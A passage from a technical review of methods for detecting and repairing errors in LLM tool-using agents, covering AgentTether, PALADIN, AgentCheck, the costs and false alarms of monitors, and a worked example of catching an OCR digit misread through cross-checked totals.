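To find out what gets past the rules, Ye and Lin let agents use all their tools but made every call return either nothing or text from the wrong datasheet. In 100 such runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, the agents declined to answer or failed to finish 92 times. The other eight runs all produced wrong answers, six of which accurately reported what the wrong document said. A third check searched the right datasheet for the text the agent had quoted. It flagged all 11 stored quotations from the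 runs with the wrong document, including five from agents that had declined to answer.

None of this would catch the misread supplier code, because the agent did open the invoice and the OCR text does contain 88-114. But the rules add almost no overhead, and they expose runs in which a correct answer gives false reassurance. In live use, only 14 logged jobs could have triggered a flag, and none did. A person found the original failure by reading a trace.

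### Repairing a failed run

When the checks have missed an error and the run has failed, the remaining option is to diagnose it and try again. Zhao and colleagues built AgentTether for this purpose, after finding that the cause of a failed banking task usually lay several steps before the final failure. It works in a loop:

1. It divides the trace into units, each with an observation, the agent's reasoning, an action and its result. It links units that share data or an error.
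2. Two detectors mark unusual units. One has learned what normal work looks like from 21,143 successful runs on other tasks, and the other compares units within the same run.
3. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the marked parts and names the root cause, the turning point and ways to recover.
4. The program puts short instructions at the start of the next run. It also keeps a list of which problems are fixed and which remain.
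5. During that run, it watches for repeated calls and departures from the instructions, and adds reminders to the tool results.

The loop ends when the agent completes the task or has used three reruns. The table shows results for the 83 banking tasks that Qwen3.7-max initially failed. Every method had the same number of reruns.

| What the agent received | Tasks repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 |
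| The grader's assessment of the failure | 17 |
| Its own written reflection | 22 |
| AgentTether's diagnosis | 39 |
| The diagnosis and reminders during the run | 49 |

With GPT-5.4, AgentTether repaired 56 of 86 failed banking tasks, while plain reruns repaired 15. The agents' own reflections were no better than plain reruns, which fits earlier research on self-correction without outside information.

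It isn't clear that AgentTether succeeds by finding the exact source of an error. The parts it marked included the first wrong or missing action in 56 of 78 runs, but the unit it ranked most suspicious was a median of 5.5 units away from that action. A rule that favors recent steps did almost as well, at 6.0. Still, when Zhao and colleagues removed the detector trained on normal runs, repairs fell from 49 to 23, about as many as plain reruns fixed. Repair apparently depends more on showing the language model the right region of the trace than on identifying the exact step.

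#### Why a diagnosis wears off

Zhao and colleagues also examined 173 reruns in which the agent received a diagnosis at the start and no reminders. They listed the concrete instructions in each diagnosis, such as an action to avoid, and recorded when the agent first broke one. Right after the start, 99% of the agents were following their instructions. The share fell to 71% by the fifth tool call and below half at the thirteenth, or at the eighth in banking.

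On these figures, each further call led roughly 4% to 8% of the agents that had followed every instruction so far to break one. The measure is strict, because an agent that broke one instruction and then returned to the plan is counted as having left it permanently. It also includes wrong diagnoses, which an agent might be right to ignore. Even so, a rerun of a long task can easily need 20 calls, so a correct diagnosis given only at the start would often lose its effect before the agent reached the step that matters.

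Reminders address this, but they can also do harm. In banking, 13 tasks succeeded only with reminders and 3 succeeded only without them. Agents received an average of 11.3 reminders on the 13 tasks and 29.3 on the other 3. On those 3 tasks, repeated warnings about a necessary action could lead the agent to change its plan instead of taking the action.

AgentTether also requires a signal that a run has failed. The benchmark supplies this signal, but in the supplier run the final payment went through, so no failure would be reported and the repair would never start.

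### Training agents to recover

Another approach is to train the agent itself to recover from errors. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) cut off recorded tool tasks at a failure and had GPT-5 write a continuation in which the agent recovers. They trained four small open models on more than 50,000 such examples, with extra weight on the recovery steps. When the trained agent encounters an error, it also looks up the most similar of about 55 known failures and follows the recommended response.

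| Model | Recovery rate before training (%) | After training, without the lookup (%) | After training, with the lookup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8 | 48.6 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9 | 81.2 | 96.1 |

The gains are large, but GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce responses that GPT-5 grades highly. It is also uncertain how well the training carries over, because the recovery rates Vuddanti and colleagues report for unfamiliar errors are the same as those in their main test.

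The main problem for upstream errors is that the known failures are mostly explicit, such as timeouts and missing files. The recommended response to a rejected request is to reread the tool's documentation, correct the parameters and resend the request. The rejection at step 3 of the supplier run would match this case fairly well, so the agent would correct the currency. That is the wrong repair, and training of this kind could make an agent better at it.

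### Testing a repair on the same fault

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool for testing whether a repair works. It records a normal run, including every tool response, then reruns the agent with the same responses except for one that it alters. Once the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, the real tools supply the responses. The developer then adds a repair, and the agent runs a third time with the same alteration. If the agent now passes the checks it had failed, the tool reports the fix as confirmed.

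For the supplier task, a developer could use this to see whether a comparison of company names stops the payment.

Mazumder and Lia tried several repairs on Llama 3.3 70B, with ten test cases for each fault. The table shows how many it passed with and without automatic retries.

| Fault | No repair | With retries |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 |
| Permission denied | 3 | 10 |
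| Outdated value | 4 | 3 |
| Two contradictory values | 6 | 7 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 | 2 |
| Empty result | 1 | 2 |

Retries worked when a visible error triggered them. Combining all the repairs also raised the score for empty results to 7, but outdated, contradictory and irrelevant data remained difficult. Small differences in the table mean little, because the same model passed 8 of the server-error cases without any repair in the main comparison.

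The perfect score for denied permissions is misleading because AgentCheck alters only one call. A retry therefore succeeds, while a real denial would usually persist. In the tests with outdated data, a second call would presumably also have returned the current value, but nothing prompted the program to make one. Mazumder and Lia caution that a confirmed fix applies only to one fault in one scenario.

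### Costs and false alarms

The studies measured different things on different tasks, so the table compares the kinds of cost rather than ranking the remedies.

| Remedy | Added cost | False alarms or harm | Errors that get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules (Outcome Monitors) | 7% more model cost, no extra model calls | 1.39% of correct results | Swapped identifiers, truncated results |
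| RetryRealistic's Monitor | 6.4 model calls per run, beside the agent's 11 steps | Rejected some correct answers | Answers that agree with incomplete data |
| Rules on the tool log | Almost none | None in 207 extractions | Misreadings, the wrong document |
| AgentTether | Up to three reruns, but 13% fewer tokens than plain reruns | Reminders spoiled 3 of 83 banking tasks | Failures that nobody reports |
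| PALADIN | Training, and up to about one more step per task | No separate figure | Errors without a message |

More model calls don't guarantee a better check. Panthi and Abdelfattah compared their notes with a language model that reviewed each tool call before the agent made it. The reviewer raised completion by 3.75 points and model costs by 498%, while the notes raised completion by 15 points. The comparison slightly disadvantages the reviewer, which saw the request but not the faulty result.

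Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when most results are correct. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tool results are wrong. The learned rules caught 79.6% of the ToolMaze faults, which would be about 80 of the 100. They would also flag about 138 of the 9,900 correct results, so only 37% of the flags would mark real errors. If the errors were corruptions inside plausible strings, that share would fall to 14%. A schema check alone did worse in an early test, catching 55% of the faults and flagging 18% of the correct results.

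The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. In 114 pairs of runs without faults, the notes wrongly appeared in 14 runs. Five tasks succeeded only with the notes and five only without them, so the notes had no overall effect on the success rate. False alarms would do more damage in a program that canceled a payment at every flag.

### Which check catches an 8 read as a 6

In question P092 of the Treasury benchmark, 16 of 30 attempts gave the balance of the unemployment accounts as 6,679,296,407.45 dollars, with a 6 where the page has a faint 8. Most of the checks in this section would accept that number.

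| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Schema: is it an amount in dollars and cents? | Passes |
| Range: is it within 1% of a rough estimate? | Passes, since the error is 0.00003% |
| Tool log: did the agent open the file and extract the table? | Passes |
| Grounding: does the number appear in the OCR text? | Passes if OCR misread the digit, fails if the agent did |
| Second reading: does another attempt give the same number? | Passes about half of the time |
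| Totals: does it equal receipts minus withdrawals? | Fails by exactly 2,000.00 |

On this question, the second reading would flag correct answers at a higher rate than the common wrong one. Suppose a developer picks two of the 30 attempts at random and flags the first if they disagree. If the first has the misread 6, the second disagrees in 14 of 29 cases, or 48%. If the first is right, the second disagrees in 19 of 29 cases, or 66%.

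Comparing the totals to the exact cent shows whether a figure is wrong. If they differ by 2,000 and only one digit is wrong, that digit must be the thousands digit, and it should be 2 higher.

One failed comparison doesn't prove that the balance is the wrong number, because OCR could have misread the receipts or the withdrawals instead. The page allows three comparisons, and if only one figure is wrong, their pattern identifies it:

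| Wrong figure | Receipts minus withdrawals | Grand total minus railroad account | Sum of 51 state balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| The balance | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Receipts or withdrawals | Fails | Agrees | Agrees |
| Grand total or railroad account | Agrees | Fails | Agrees |
| One state's balance | Agrees | Agrees | Fails |

It is safest to start with comparisons that use few figures. If OCR misreads 1% of figures independently, at least one of the 51 state balances will be wrong 40% of the time, and their sum will then make a correct balance look wrong. For the first comparison, which uses only two figures, the risk is 2%.

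The method in Outcome Monitors probably wouldn't have learned this relationship, because the linear rules in the ToolMaze test connect two numbers and this one needs three. Someone who knows how the table works has to write it down. The pipeline should also hold back any value that fails the check, since agents on other Treasury questions ran a similar check, got the right figure and still reported the wrong one. It should then reread the thousands digit at a higher resolution. If the digit is an 8, the pipeline can correct the balance and recalculate everything that used it. If the page itself has a 6, the figure is a misprint like the one in the Census Bureau's accounts, and the answer should give both figures.
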